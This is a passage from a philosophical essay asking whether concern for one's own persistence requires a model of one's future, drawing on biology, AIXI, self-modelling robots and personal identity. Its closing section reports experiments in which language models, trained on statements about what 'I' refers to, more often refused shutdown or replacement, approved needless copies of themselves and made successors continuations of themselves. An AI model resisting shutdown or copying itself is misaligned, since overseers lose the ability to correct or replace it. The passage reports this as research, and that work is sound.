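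A candle flame also lasts only as long as its supplies do, so Jonas's argument may seem to give flames a stake in their existence too. One answer is that a flame doesn't make the wick that channels its fuel, whereas a cell's membrane holds together the chemicals whose reactions rebuild it. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) credits the biologist Stuart Kauffman with the idea of such a cycle, in which structures channel energy into the work of rebuilding those same structures. Biologists call this mutual dependence closure, and *Life as Plasmas* uses it to mark the step "from a flame to a cell". *A Matter of Time* (2026) also uses closure to distinguish organisms from things like flames, but denies that closure amounts to agency. A cell that depends on constant rebuilding may still do nothing about a threat to it.

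### Getting worse before dying

Ezequiel Di Paolo found a related gap in Weber and Varela's argument. In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), he pointed out that a cell either goes on producing itself or doesn't. A sick or hungry cell is still producing itself, so by this standard it is doing as well as any other. Nothing would be bad for the cell while it lived, and once it died there would be no cell left to harm.

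Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity. An adaptive organism can tell whether its condition is moving towards or away from the limits of what it can survive, and it responds accordingly before it reaches them. Suppose a cell dies when its energy store falls below 20 units. One cell has 40 units and is losing 4 a minute, while another has 30 and is gaining 2. A cell that responded only on reaching 20 would respond too late. A cell that is sensitive to both the level and its direction can treat the first condition as more urgent, despite the larger store, without calculating that it has five minutes left.

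A system can respond to a trend without representing any later situation. Many industrial controllers, for example, respond to how fast a temperature is rising as well as to the temperature itself, which lets them turn down the heat before it overshoots. A defender of claim 2 could say that responding to a trend is already a forecast. But if such a response were enough for a projected self-model, claim 2 would be true of the bacterium only because the claim required almost nothing.

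The bacterium doesn't fit Di Paolo's description perfectly, because it mostly senses the sugar outside it rather than its own condition. Julius Adler reported in 1969 that *E. coli* mutants unable to use the sugar galactose still swam towards it, and that normal bacteria swam towards some chemicals that only resembled their food. These bacteria were following a sign of food, not monitoring how well they were doing. But *E. coli* also has a receptor that responds to the cell's own energy supply, and swimming guided by that receptor is much closer to what Di Paolo described.

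### Does anything matter to a bacterium?

Oil is good for an engine even though nothing matters to the engine, and sugar may be good for a bacterium only in the same way. Di Paolo and other enactivists, who think that minds grow out of the activity by which organisms maintain themselves, can reply that an engine fails only by its owner's standard. When an engine seizes up, the metal is still there, and it hasn't failed as metal. But a bacterium that runs out of energy soon stops existing, whether or not anybody had a use for it.

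This reply shows that the bacterium has a standard of its own, but not that it minds falling short of it. A man under deep anaesthesia still regulates his blood sugar, which is good for him, but at that moment it doesn't matter to him.

Sims (2022), in *Self-Concern Across Scales*, avoids some of this difficulty by defining self-concern as a system's tendency to respond to disturbances by bringing about states in which it can keep maintaining itself. He says that self-concern in this sense doesn't involve beliefs, desires or self-awareness. It can even differ from a person's own concern, because as we age, parts of the body get worse at restoring themselves, while we may become more anxious to survive. Showing that every living thing has self-concern in this sense therefore doesn't show that any of them cares about surviving in the way an anxious old man does.

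Critics may then suspect that "concern" is just a new name for biological function, since we could replace it with "tendency to restore itself" and predict the bacterium's movements equally well. Jonas would have said that this leaves something out. He imagined a God who was a pure mathematician and saw an organism only as a pattern that matter passes through, like a wave. Jonas thought such a God would miss that the organism was alive, and that we notice only because we are alive ourselves and know from the inside what it is to need something. Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward objected in *Lived Experience and Cognitive Science* (2016) that this is anthropomorphism. They are right that Jonas's inference is weak. We feel some of our needs but not our need for vitamin K, so having a need is poor evidence of feeling it.

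Enactivists can keep the rest of Jonas's argument without attributing an inner life to bacteria. In *Mind in Life* (2007), Evan Thompson defends a version of the argument but doubts that a single cell has experiences. He and Di Paolo must still hold that some outcomes are failures for the bacterium, whatever an observer thinks, and that the bacterium itself responds to the difference between failure and success. Both claims seem true, so a bacterium that steers by its energy supply plausibly has normative concern without forecasting anything. Someone who reserves the word "concern" for creatures with feelings can reject this description, but they would be disagreeing about how to use the word.

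Concern requires a response to the difference. *Origins of biological teleology* (García-Valdecasas and Deacon, 2024) describes a much simpler self-maintaining system, called autogenic. Its molecules help one another to form, and a by-product assembles into a shell that keeps them together. If the shell breaks open where there are raw materials, the reactions start again and a new shell forms. The paper presents this as a proof of principle for a simple kind of purpose. It may be one, but by Di Paolo's test the system has no concern, because it can't tell a threat from an opportunity and can't do anything about its condition until its shell has already broken.

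### Bickhard on success and error

A critic can still ask how physical processes could give rise to a standard of success. Bickhard, in *The Interactivist Model*, starts from two kinds of stability. An atom would last in isolation, and it stays as it is unless something hits it hard enough. A candle flame goes out in isolation because it needs fuel and oxygen. The flame helps to supply both, because its heat melts and vaporises the wax, and the rising hot air draws in fresh air from below. Bickhard calls such a process self-maintenant.

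A candle flame can only burn, so it can do nothing to keep itself going when the wax runs out. A bacterium can swim or tumble, and it switches between them as conditions change. Bickhard calls the bacterium *recursively* self-maintenant, because it maintains its ability to maintain itself. In both the flame and the bacterium, a process serves a function if it helps keep the system going. That contribution counts as a success relative to the system's persistence, which Bickhard doesn't claim is good in itself.

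Many philosophers instead trace functions to natural selection. They say the heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts were selected for doing so. Bickhard objects with a thought experiment from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, in which a lion pops into existence, identical molecule for molecule to a lion in the zoo. It has no ancestors, so on the selection view its heart has no function, even though it pumps blood just as the zoo lion's does. Bickhard adds that a new organ must be useful before selection can favour it. If he is right, the vole's stake in keeping warm depends on how its body works now, while its ancestry explains how it came to have such a body.

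Bickhard also explains how an organism can be wrong. Whether swimming helps a bacterium depends on what happens after it starts, so the act presupposes that the water ahead is suitable. He calls this anticipation, and says it is false *for the organism* if events go outside the range its internal processes are prepared for. In this account, the future only has to turn out as the act presupposes. The bacterium doesn't need to represent the water ahead, just as a person sitting down doesn't need to think about whether the chair will hold. A frog with two flies and a worm in reach, however, has to select one, and Bickhard thinks it needs internal indications of what it could do next.

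Bickhard insists that organisms must sometimes be able to detect their own errors, since otherwise they couldn't learn from them. Adler's mutants show how demanding this is. These bacteria swim towards galactose they can't use, which doesn't help keep them alive, so it is an error by the standard of function. But unless something in the bacterium changes as a result, only the biologist can detect the error. A bacterium that stopped swimming towards the galactose because its energy was falling would meet Bickhard's condition without predicting anything about its own future.

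His account of function is too broad to be an account of concern, because it applies even to systems as simple as a flame. Drawing in air serves a function for the flame, but hardly anyone would say that the flame cares about air.

### Nave on the free energy principle

Nave argues in *A Drive to Survive* (2025) that Friston's theory of self-consciousness isn't a mathematical version of Jonas's argument, though both begin with things that last. Friston's free energy principle applies to an oil drop as well as to a vole, because both keep to their most probable states. For Nave, an organism is unstable to begin with and lasts only because it keeps producing itself, not because it defends a stable state against disturbances.

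In a passage read out on Brain Inspired's *BI 242 Kathryn Nave*, Nave writes that the structures directing an organism's flows of energy are "themselves reciprocally dependent on those flows of energy". She thinks this distinguishes an organism from a device like a thermostat. If the furnace fails, the thermostat in a cold house is unharmed and will work again in spring. If a vole fails to keep warm, it loses the brain cells that were regulating its temperature, so keeping warm also maintains the part of the vole that does the regulating. A formula that compares actual with typical temperatures describes the thermostat and the vole in the same terms, so it leaves out why only the vole has anything to lose.

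The title of Nave's doctoral thesis, *Every body's gotta eat* (2022), makes the point more bluntly. A vole that perfectly predicted its own starvation would still starve. The usual reply on Friston's behalf is that hunger is a surprising state for a vole, but this leaves out why the vole needs food, which is to keep rebuilding its body.

Friston and his colleagues have published two defences that bear on this, although neither was written in reply to the book. In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) reject the charge that the free energy principle mistakes features of a mathematical model for features of the thing modelled. They say scientists can use the principle to model systems that look as if they were modelling their own surroundings. This answers the complaint that the principle gets organisms wrong, because it isn't a claim about what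 organisms are made of or do inside. But the method applies to everything that persists, so it can't explain why persistence is at stake for some of those things.

The other defence changes the mathematics. In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2023), Friston and colleagues state the principle in terms of whole trajectories and separate inert things from active ones. In this version, a caterpillar that becomes a moth does not have to return to its earlier states, as long as it follows a probable path. This is a good answer to the objection that organisms have no fixed set of states, but a poorer one to the objection about self-production, because a planet follows a highly probable path and does nothing to make itself.

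If Nave is right, an organism has something at stake because it has to produce itself, and a system could predict its own future in detail and still have nothing at stake. In that case, Friston's theory gives no reason to think that having something at stake requires predicting the future.

### One meal in a model of learning

Animals learn what to do about their needs, and it may seem that learning to stay alive must involve foreseeing death. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin showed how an animal could manage without in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). In their model, an animal has a set point for each bodily variable, and its drive measures how far it is from all of them. For a single variable, the drive and the reward are:

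*D*(*h*) = (|*h*\* − *h*|ⁿ)^(1/*m*)

*r* = *D*(*h*) − *D*(*h* + *k*)

Here *h* is the current level, *h*\* is the set point and *k* is the change that an outcome, such as a meal, produces. The exponents *n* and *m* determine how steeply the drive rises with distance from the set point. The reward, *r*, is how much the outcome reduces the drive.

Suppose a vole has a set point of 10 units of fuel, and that *n* is 4 and *m* is 3. It has 6 units and eats a mouthful of seeds worth 2. Its distance from the set point falls from 4 to 2, so its drive falls from about 6.35 to 2.52 and the reward is 3.83. The same mouthful is worth less as the vole fills up:

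| Fuel before eating | Fuel after eating | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 3.83 |
| 8 | 10 | 2.52 |
| 9 | 11 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 12 | −2.52 |

The vole can turn these rewards into a habit. It might store a value for turning left at a certain stump when it has 6 units, starting at 0, and move that value halfway towards the reward it gets on each trip. If the left turn always leads to the seeds, the value rises to 1.92, then 2.87, then 3.35, and before long the vole turns left whenever it is hungry. One can call the stored value a prediction of reward, but it is a single number based on past meals. It doesn't represent the state of the vole's body after the next meal, let alone whether the vole will survive the winter.

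Keramati and Gutkin proved that, as long as later rewards count for less than earlier ones, an animal that maximizes this reward will also keep its body as close as possible to its set points over time. Such habits can even protect the body before anything has gone wrong. Alcohol lowers a rat's temperature, but rats repeatedly injected with it after the same signal cool down less and less, because they begin to produce heat when the signal comes. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animal learned to do the same. It produced heat at the signal because doing so had been rewarded before, without representing the coming cold.

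The model doesn't explain why the set point should matter. If a programmer changed it from 10 to 3, the simulated vole would pursue near-starvation just as efficiently and come to no harm, because nothing in the simulation has to be rebuilt from food. A real vole with that set point would soon die. The simulation therefore shows that a system can regulate itself, learn and prepare for trouble without projecting a model of itself into the future. The reason for calling the set point the vole's own would have to come from Jonas and Nave.

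### Pain without foresight

Someone who thinks concern must be felt won't be persuaded by bacteria and simulated voles, but newborn babies are harder to dismiss. Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors believed babies hardly felt pain. In 1987, Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues reported that premature babies who received the painkiller fentanyl during heart surgery had much smaller hormonal stress responses than those who didn't, and fewer complications afterwards.

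Stress hormones help regulate the body, so their release doesn't prove that the babies felt anything. Sezgin Goksan and colleagues found stronger evidence in 2015, when they scanned the brains of ten newborns and ten adults while lightly pricking their feet. Of the 20 brain regions active in the adults, 18 were also active in the babies. This evidence is still indirect, because several of the regions involved in feeling also help to regulate the body. But babies also grimace, scream and pull the foot away, and few people now doubt that they feel pain.

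If a baby's pain feels bad to her, things matter to her even though she almost certainly has no idea how she will be tomorrow. Even if pain includes an urge for it to stop, and that urge concerns the next moment, she can want the pain to stop without predicting whether it will or how she would feel afterwards. Claim 2 is therefore probably false of felt caring as well. This argument doesn't establish which animals have feelings, so it doesn't settle whether the bee does.

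### Frankfurt and Jaworska on caring

Most of what adults care about has little to do with pain or metabolism. Kyselo (2014), in *The body social*, extends Jonas's idea to human relationships. Just as an organism must both stay distinct from its surroundings and take in matter from them, a person must both be a distinct individual and depend on others. As evidence that this puts people at risk, she cites research in which being left out of a game activated some of the same brain circuits as physical pain. But the idea of a precarious social self doesn't explain what it takes to care about one thing rather than another. Frankfurt gives the most demanding answer to that question.

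On Frankfurt's account, a man who cares about his garden is invested in it, so he gains when it flourishes and loses when it dies. He also has to keep guiding his actions by its needs, so Frankfurt thinks the man must see himself as having a future.

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska thinks this asks too much. In *Caring and Internality* (2007), she describes caring as a pattern of emotions centred on one thing. Suppose a two-year-old boy sees his mother crying. He looks worried, brings her his blanket, stays close and cheers up when she smiles. On another day he is upset when she leaves and delighted when she returns. These emotions make sense together because they all respond to how things are with her. The boy can't ask himself whether he wants to be moved by them, but it would be strange to deny that he cares about his mother. The pattern lasts for months and gives his life some unity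 over that time, without requiring him to think of his life as extending through time.

His case also separates two futures that Frankfurt treats as one. To be afraid for his mother, the boy has to expect something bad to happen to her, but he doesn't have to predict anything about himself.

Jaworska had made a similar argument about people with Alzheimer's disease in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999). The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin had held that people with advanced dementia can no longer judge what would make their lives go well as a whole, and that their earlier wishes should therefore take priority over what they now seem to want. Jaworska replied that valuing something doesn't require a view of one's whole life. On her account, people who value something, rather than just wanting it, think it would be a mistake to stop valuing it, and their self-respect depends on living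 up to it. One of her examples is Dr B., a retired academic whom the psychologist Steven Sabat got to know at a day centre. His memory was badly impaired, but he was proud to be taking part in Sabat's research, which he regarded as serious work, and he had little interest in the games the centre organised.

Both cases count against Frankfurt if he means that carers must reflect on their desires or picture a life ahead of them. They count less against the weaker claim that carers need some foresight about themselves. A two-year-old usually knows that his bath comes after supper, and Dr B. could presumably look forward to Sabat's next visit, much as K.C. could choose a later sum of money without being able to imagine spending it. So neither the child nor Dr B. wholly lacked a projected self-model. Jaworska shows that caring needs much less foresight than Frankfurt supposed, and her description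 of the emotions gives no reason to think it needs any foresight about oneself. But no one has yet found a person who cares in her sense and has no such foresight.

### Is survival what the bacterium cares about?

Jonas thought that every organism is concerned with its own existence. If he was right, even the modest claim is false, since a bacterium would be concerned with its survival without having a model of itself in the future.

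A creature isn't always concerned about what its activity achieves. Voles that mate have descendants, but no one supposes that a mating vole is concerned about its great-grandchildren. Similarly, the bacterium stays alive by swimming towards sugar, but it responds only to the sugar, or at most to its own falling energy. It would respond in the same way if running out of energy were damaging but never fatal. The same is true of a vole that bolts from an owl, and of the baby who wants her foot to stop hurting. Each benefits from what it does and may live longer as a result, but nothing in its behaviour distinguishes a concern to go on existing from a concern to be fed, to get away or to be free of pain. To be concerned about existing as such, a creature seems to need some way of registering that it might not exist, and since it can never sense its own nonexistence, it could only represent it.

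## Is a model of one's own future enough to make one care about it?

A creature that can't represent its own nonexistence is probably not concerned about existing as such, even if it works hard to stay fed. Claim 3 is the further claim that a projected self-model is sufficient for concern for persistence, so a system that could foresee its own end would care whether it persisted. The thermostat that predicted its own flat battery was a counterexample, but a defender of claim 3 might dismiss it as too crude. A fairer test would use a system that predicts as well as anything could, foresees its own end and can prevent it.

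### An agent that can predict its own death

AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideally intelligent agent, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published in 2000. No real computer could run it, but theorists can prove things about how it would behave. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It considers an enormous range of hypotheses about its surroundings, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward.

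Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, worked out how such an agent would treat its own death. They start from a technical oddity. The probabilities of all the possible next percepts normally add up to 1, but in some of AIXI's hypotheses they add up to less. Suppose a hypothesis gives a green light a probability of 0.6 and a red light 0.3, and allows for nothing else. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the probability that the agent will never receive another percept:

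*L*(*h*, *a*) = 1 − Σₑ ν(*e*|*h*, *a*)

Here *h* is everything that has happened so far, *a* is the action the agent is considering, and ν(*e*|*h*, *a*) is the probability of the percept *e* under the hypothesis. AIXI chooses each action in response to its latest percept, so if no percept arrives, it can't act again, which Martin and colleagues call death.

They prove that death in this sense has the same value for the agent as entering a state it can never leave, where the reward is always 0. Nobody has to program the 0 into the agent, because once the rewards stop, nothing more is added to the total.

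Suppose the agent can either carry on for ten more steps or end itself at once, and that later rewards count as much as earlier ones. If each step brings a reward of +1, carrying on is worth 10 and ending is worth 0, so the agent carries on. If each step brings −1, carrying on is worth −10, so the agent ends itself. It foresees the same ten steps and the same ending in both cases, and only the rewards differ. If each step brought 0, the agent would still foresee its death perfectly but have no preference.

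Subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't usually affect what an agent like this does, because it makes every option worse by the same amount. In the example, subtracting 2 from each step reverses the choice because the value of death stays at 0. The designers could give the agent an explicit death state and subtract 2 from its reward too. Ten steps of being dead would then be worth −20, and the agent would again prefer the option worth −10. Martin and colleagues therefore treat the range of rewards as a kind of setting for the agent's drive to preserve itself.

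*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which death is only a risk. At each step, an agent can take a safe action for a reward of 1 or a risky one for a reward of 2, but half the time the risky action kills it before the reward arrives. The first reward counts for half its value, the next for a quarter, and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Always choosing the risky one is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so the safe action is better. If the rewards were −1 and −2 instead, the totals would be −1 and −2/3. The agent would then do better with the risky action, even though each reward is worse, because it would probably die sooner and stop receiving them.

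Even the agent that continues for ten steps doesn't care about its own existence. If it were offered a single reward of 11 followed by immediate death, it would take it. A defender of claim 3 might say that anything with goals has a reason to keep existing, since it can usually achieve more that way. This is often true, but the reason comes from the goals, and some goals are best served by ceasing to exist.

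The agent also becomes too optimistic about its survival. Suppose it starts by giving equal probability to two hypotheses, that every step carries a 10 per cent risk of death and that no step carries any. If it survives 20 steps, the probability it gives the risky hypothesis falls from 50 per cent to about 11 per cent, because surviving that long was unlikely if the risk was real. Only its own death could correct the mistake, and it can't observe that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI becomes ever more certain that it will survive the actions it takes, even if they are dangerous. It may still expect to die if it does something it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff. AIXI would become just as confident if all its rewards were negative and it would be better off dead, although Hohwy's supporters see optimism about persisting as a sign of something basic to any system that lasts.

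Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the missing probability represents death. A hypothesis in this theory is a kind of computer program, and a program can get stuck and stop producing predictions. The missing 0.1 could then represent complete ignorance about what comes next, rather than a prediction that nothing will. This objection doesn't affect an agent with an explicit death state, whose forecast includes its own end. Wyeth and Hutter also point out that anyone who accepts the death interpretation has to decide how much a history that stops is worth, which the probabilities don't determine.

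A defender of claim 3 has a better objection. AIXI predicts a series of percepts, and nothing in the series represents AIXI. A prediction that the series will end is about AIXI only in the way that the Z-landers' talk of rain, in Perry's example, is about Z-land, which they never mention. If AIXI doesn't represent itself, it has no projected self-model, and its indifference to death is not a counterexample to claim 3.

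### Robots that model their own bodies

Some real machines represent themselves. In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot that worked out its own shape. It could sense the angles of its eight joints and the tilt of its body, but it had no information about how its parts fitted together. After a random movement, its software produced 15 models of its body that might explain the resulting tilt. The software then looked for the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, since trying it would be most informative. After 16 movements, the software picked the most accurate model and used it to try out ways of walking in simulation.

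The robot then performed the most promising gait. It didn't go exactly as far as the model predicted, but it moved forward consistently, unlike when it moved at random. When part of a leg came off, the software shortened that leg in the model and found a different way to walk.

Robots don't always need a self-model to recover from damage. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) distinguishes robots that model themselves from those that find a new way to move without a self-model. The latter often depend on the damaged body being fairly similar to the one their designers simulated, while robots that model themselves can cope with larger changes.

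In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a humanoid robot identify which of two bodies in a camera image was its own, without prior information about its appearance. During training, the software learned that the robot's current joint angles should fit one of the bodies in the current image and probably neither body in an image from another time. It then chose the right body 99.7 per cent of the time when the other was a person, and 99.5 per cent of the time in a simulation with two identical robots.

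The software then used the outlines it had chosen to learn what space the robot's body would fill for any combination of joint angles. This step depended on the first. When the researchers deliberately mixed up the two bodies in half of the images, the match between the predicted and the actual body fell from 0.90 to 0.11, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With the accurate model, the robot could plan its movements. It got its hand close enough to a small lamp to switch it on in 44 of 50 attempts, and in 10 of 14 when it had to reach through a hole in a board. The model represents the body's shape but not its forces or balance, so the researchers had to support the robot when it copied a person's whole-body movements.

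Both robots have at least a simple projected self-model. Bongard's robot predicts how far it will travel if it moves in a certain way. But the programmers decided that going further was better. If they had scored gaits differently, the robot could have used the same model to find the gait most likely to tip it over. When its leg broke, the software changed a length in the model and searched for the best gait again, without treating the damage as a misfortune.

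A defender of claim 3 can reply that these robots predict where their bodies will be, not whether those bodies will last. Engineers could address this by adding a prediction of when each joint will wear out. The software could then choose the gaits that wear out the joints most slowly or most quickly, and nothing in the prediction would favour either choice.

### Hazlitt on imagining one's future

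Robots might lack something that every person who can foresee the future has. But in *An Essay on the Principles of Human Action* (1805; reprinted in *The Collected Works of William Hazlitt*, 1903), the English essayist William Hazlitt gave a reason to think that foresight alone can't explain why people care about themselves either.

Suppose a woman and her brother both have dental appointments on Friday. She can feel her own toothache now and remember yesterday's, but she can't feel or remember her brother's. Friday's pain doesn't exist yet, so she can only imagine it, and she can imagine her brother's pain on Friday too. Hazlitt thought that people use the same faculty in the same way to imagine their own future pain and someone else's. If so, her ability to imagine her own pain doesn't explain why she dreads it more than his.

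Hazlitt concluded that people have no built-in bias towards their own future. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him, he later called the ideas behind this argument his "metaphysical discovery" and used them against the view that all human action is selfish. He thought adults usually put themselves first out of habit, and because they know their own feelings better than other people's and so imagine them more vividly.

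Vividness probably matters, since people save more for retirement after seeing an aged picture of their own face, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A novelist may imagine her heroine's old age in much more detail than her own and still pay into a pension for herself. Hazlitt could attribute this to habit, but a habit of looking after oneself would be an addition to a model of one's future, and according to claim 3, the model alone is enough.

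The argument also assumes that we can be concerned about our future only by imagining it, but K.C. was willing to wait for money even though he couldn't imagine the next day. Evolution may have given us dispositions to protect ourselves that don't depend on imagination. This objection weakens Hazlitt's conclusion that we are naturally unbiased, but it doesn't support claim 3.

### Velleman on anticipation

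Velleman (1996), in *Self to Self*, gives an account of anticipation on which the woman imagines the two pains differently. Velleman first asks what someone does when he imagines being Napoleon. The person might picture a battlefield as Napoleon saw it from his horse. Stokes (2011), in *Uniting the perspectival subject*, calls the person from whose position we see such a scene its notional subject, and the person doing the imagining its actual subject. Nothing in the picture of the battlefield connects the two. The same is true of a picture of a dentist's lamp, so something else must explain why the woman takes the patient under it to be herself.

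Someone who imagines being Napoleon has to stipulate whose view he is imagining. Velleman thinks anticipation needs no such stipulation, because of how the thought is connected to the experience. When the woman anticipates the drill, she prepares herself for it. The patient in the chair on Friday will remember what she expected and find the drill better or worse than that. This connection settles whose experience she is imagining, so she can think of the patient simply as "me". Nothing similar connects her thoughts to what her brother will feel in his chair.

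If Velleman is right, Hazlitt overlooked a difference between imagining one's own future and imagining somebody else's. This difference helps explain why dread has a first-person character that sympathy lacks. It also suggests how a forecast could represent its owner as "me", which Friston's account of planning doesn't explain.

But people can anticipate an experience from the inside without caring about it. The woman may anticipate the colour of the dentist's ceiling this way, yet she dreads the drill and not the ceiling because she dislikes pain. She disliked pain before she made the appointment, and anticipation explains only how that dislike comes to apply to Friday. Koban and colleagues' claim that self-in-context models become affective when they bear on well-being has the same limitation.

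Death is a special problem for this account because being dead is not an experience anyone could anticipate from the inside. A man who fears dying may anticipate pain beforehand, or picture things he would like to live to see. His fear might come from finding a point beyond which he has nothing to anticipate, but he would also have to want to live past that point. A person tired of living could recognise the same limit and feel relieved.

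### Explaining concern and justifying it

Weber discusses anticipation and prudential concern (the special concern people have for themselves), and distinguishes whom we do care about in this way from whom we ought to. Weber also argues that people can anticipate someone else's experiences. If Weber is right, anticipating a pain doesn't guarantee that the pain will be one's own, so we would need further argument to show that anticipation gives a person a good reason for special concern.

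The two questions are easy to confuse when thinking about claim 3. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except those on Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. He knows the agony will be his and will hurt as much as on any other day, and when Tuesday comes he will hate it. Parfit used the example to argue that some preferences are irrational.

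Most people agree that this man ought to care about Tuesday, but Claim 3 says that a system with the right model *will* care. If the man is possible, then someone can represent a future pain as his own and not care about it, however unreasonable that is. A defender of the claim could reply that the man doesn't fully grasp what Tuesday will be like, but would need evidence of this other than his lack of concern.

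The example is about pain, but a similar case about death is easier to believe. People who foresee their deaths calmly aren't necessarily irrational, and we don't usually suspect they have misunderstood what will happen.

### A robot that is leaking oil

A defender of claim 3 might argue that a representation isn't truly about oneself unless it moves one to act. Anderson and Perlis hold a similar view in *The roots of self-awareness*. They start from another of John Perry's examples. Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that the bag was in his own trolley. If he had thought "the only bearded philosopher in the shop is making a mess", he would have kept looking, even if he was that philosopher.

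Anderson and Perlis replace Perry with a robot called JP-B4. It has a rule that anything leaking oil needs repair, and a procedure for finding such a thing, grabbing it and towing it to the repair shop. If it stores the sentence "I am leaking oil", it will search for an object called "I" and report that it can't find one. So having the word "I" is not enough. Its programmers could instead connect the name "JP-B4" to its wheels, so that it drives to the shop whenever it believes that JP-B4 needs repair. The name would then do for the robot what "I" does for Perry.

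On their definition, the name "JP-B4" is a self-representation for the robot if three conditions hold:

- The robot uses the name to represent something.
- What the name represents is the robot.
- Whenever the robot acts on something under that name, it actually acts on itself.

Perry's thought about the bearded philosopher meets the first two conditions but fails the last, because setting out to stop the bearded philosopher wouldn't make Perry stop. Anderson and Perlis also explain how the right information gets attached to the name. The sensors in the robot's joints can only measure the robot itself, so its designers can have every reading from them filed under "JP-B4" automatically. The robot doesn't have to recognise itself first, which is similar to Metzinger's answer to the worry about a regress.

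This is a convincing account of how a system can represent itself *as* itself, but it doesn't settle whether the system cares what happens to it. The last condition determines which object the robot will act on, not whether it will help or harm that object. The robot goes for repair because of the rule that leaking things need repair, and the same rule makes it tow other leaking robots to the shop. If a programmer changed the rule so that leaking things went to the scrapyard, JP-B4 would drive itself there and still meet all three conditions.

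Someone could add the condition that a self-representation must move its owner to look after itself. Claim 3 would then be true by definition, at least for systems that could foresee their own end. But the dispute would become about what turns an ordinary model of oneself into a self-representation in this sense, and the answer could not be that the model looks further ahead.

### Adding a body that can fail

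JP-B4 is indifferent to its leak partly because nothing depends on it. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) propose building agents that have something to lose. They identify two conditions that living bodies meet and most software doesn't.

One condition is that the agent is part of its own surroundings. A real fire can damage a robot's eyes or alter the program that chooses its actions, while a fire in a typical simulation can lower the robot's score but can't do either of these things. The other condition, which Christov-Moore and colleagues call mortality, is that the agent can enter a state in which it can no longer sense, choose or act, and from which nobody will reset it. An agent has integrity to the extent that it avoids such states, and is vulnerable to the extent that changes to its own parts threaten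 its integrity.

Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that an agent in this position needs a drive to keep itself going and should also maximise its empowerment, a measure of how much its actions can affect what happens next. In the simplest case, where each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. A robot that can reach eight places has an empowerment of log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If damage to its wheels leaves it able to reach only two, its empowerment falls to 1 bit. Once it is dead, it can't affect what happens, so only one outcome remains and its empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0. An agent that tried to keep its empowerment high over a long period would avoid death and damage that made death more likely.

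An agent that tries to keep its options open might even look after others, since it can often do more with a capable partner than alone. Protecting the partner's abilities would also protect its own options. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest that an agent could come to treat reliable partners almost as parts of itself. They admit that agents may gain options in the short term by restricting others, but expect this to work poorly in the long run.

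An agent built this way would probably behave more like an animal than Bongard's robot does, but the argument doesn't support claim 3. Vulnerability and mortality make it possible for the agent to lose something, but they don't make it try to avoid the loss. If an engineer gave a fragile robot an accurate forecast of its own breakdown and a drive to minimise its empowerment, it would walk into the fire. Christov-Moore and colleagues say that a self-maintaining agent "will be forced" to act against the loss of its integrity, but this is true only in the sense that an agent that didn't would soon be gone. They recommend adding a drive to prevent that loss because the forecasts don't provide one.

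They also reverse claim 3's order of explanation. The drive comes first and makes foresight useful, because the agent needs a detailed model of itself and the world to satisfy the drive over a long period. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, likewise treats a self-model as one requirement among several. On this account, a system's good and bad states matter to the system itself only if it has a body to regulate. To have a stable emotional character, it also needs continuity over time and a self-model that connects its history to lasting values.

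On Jonas's view, even an agent driven to stay empowered would have a stake in its existence only if it had to keep rebuilding itself. A robot that had to find materials and rebuild its own controller would come closer to this than one that just switched off when its battery ran out.

### Telling a language model what it is

The most direct experiment on the effects of having a model of one's own future comes from language models, the programs behind chatbots. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) made five versions of each of five models and trained each version on statements that gave a different answer to what the word "I" refers to. The statements also covered what would count as the same individual and what would end it. None of them mentioned wanting, valuing or intending anything, and a separate model checked them to enforce this.

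Hao and Ho then described situations to the models and asked them to choose between options. In one set, a maintainer proposed to end one thing, such as the current process, while keeping everything else. The models became more likely to refuse when the proposal would end whatever they had learned to call "I":

| What "I" refers to | When "I" would end | Change in refusals (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
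| The model's exact parameters | When no copy of them exists | +45 |
| The process now running | When that process stops | +52 |
| The model's whole family | When no member is left | +27 |
| The model's goal | When no system pursues it | +8 |
| The model's preferences | When nothing has them | +24 |

The models refused less often in 14 of the 20 other combinations, so they hadn't become more protective in general. What they had learned to identify with also mattered. Models that identified with their parameters accepted being shut down 74 per cent of the time if an identical copy would take over, but only 18 per cent if the replacement was an unrelated model. Those that identified with the running process accepted 11 per cent of the time for an identical copy and 5 per cent for an unrelated model, which fits the view that even a perfect copy would be someone else.

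Some of the choices went beyond self-protection. When asked to approve a copy of themselves that would have no practical use, untrained models agreed 15 per cent of the time, while models that identified with something that can exist in several places agreed 42 to 53 per cent of the time. When asked to configure a more capable successor, models that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose to make it a continuation of themselves 43 to 48 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for untrained models.

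At first sight, this is what claim 3 predicts. The models learned what they are and when they would end, and they began to protect themselves without learning any new preference. A statement of when "I" would end also lets a model predict whether it would survive a proposed change, which is a sparse projected self-model.

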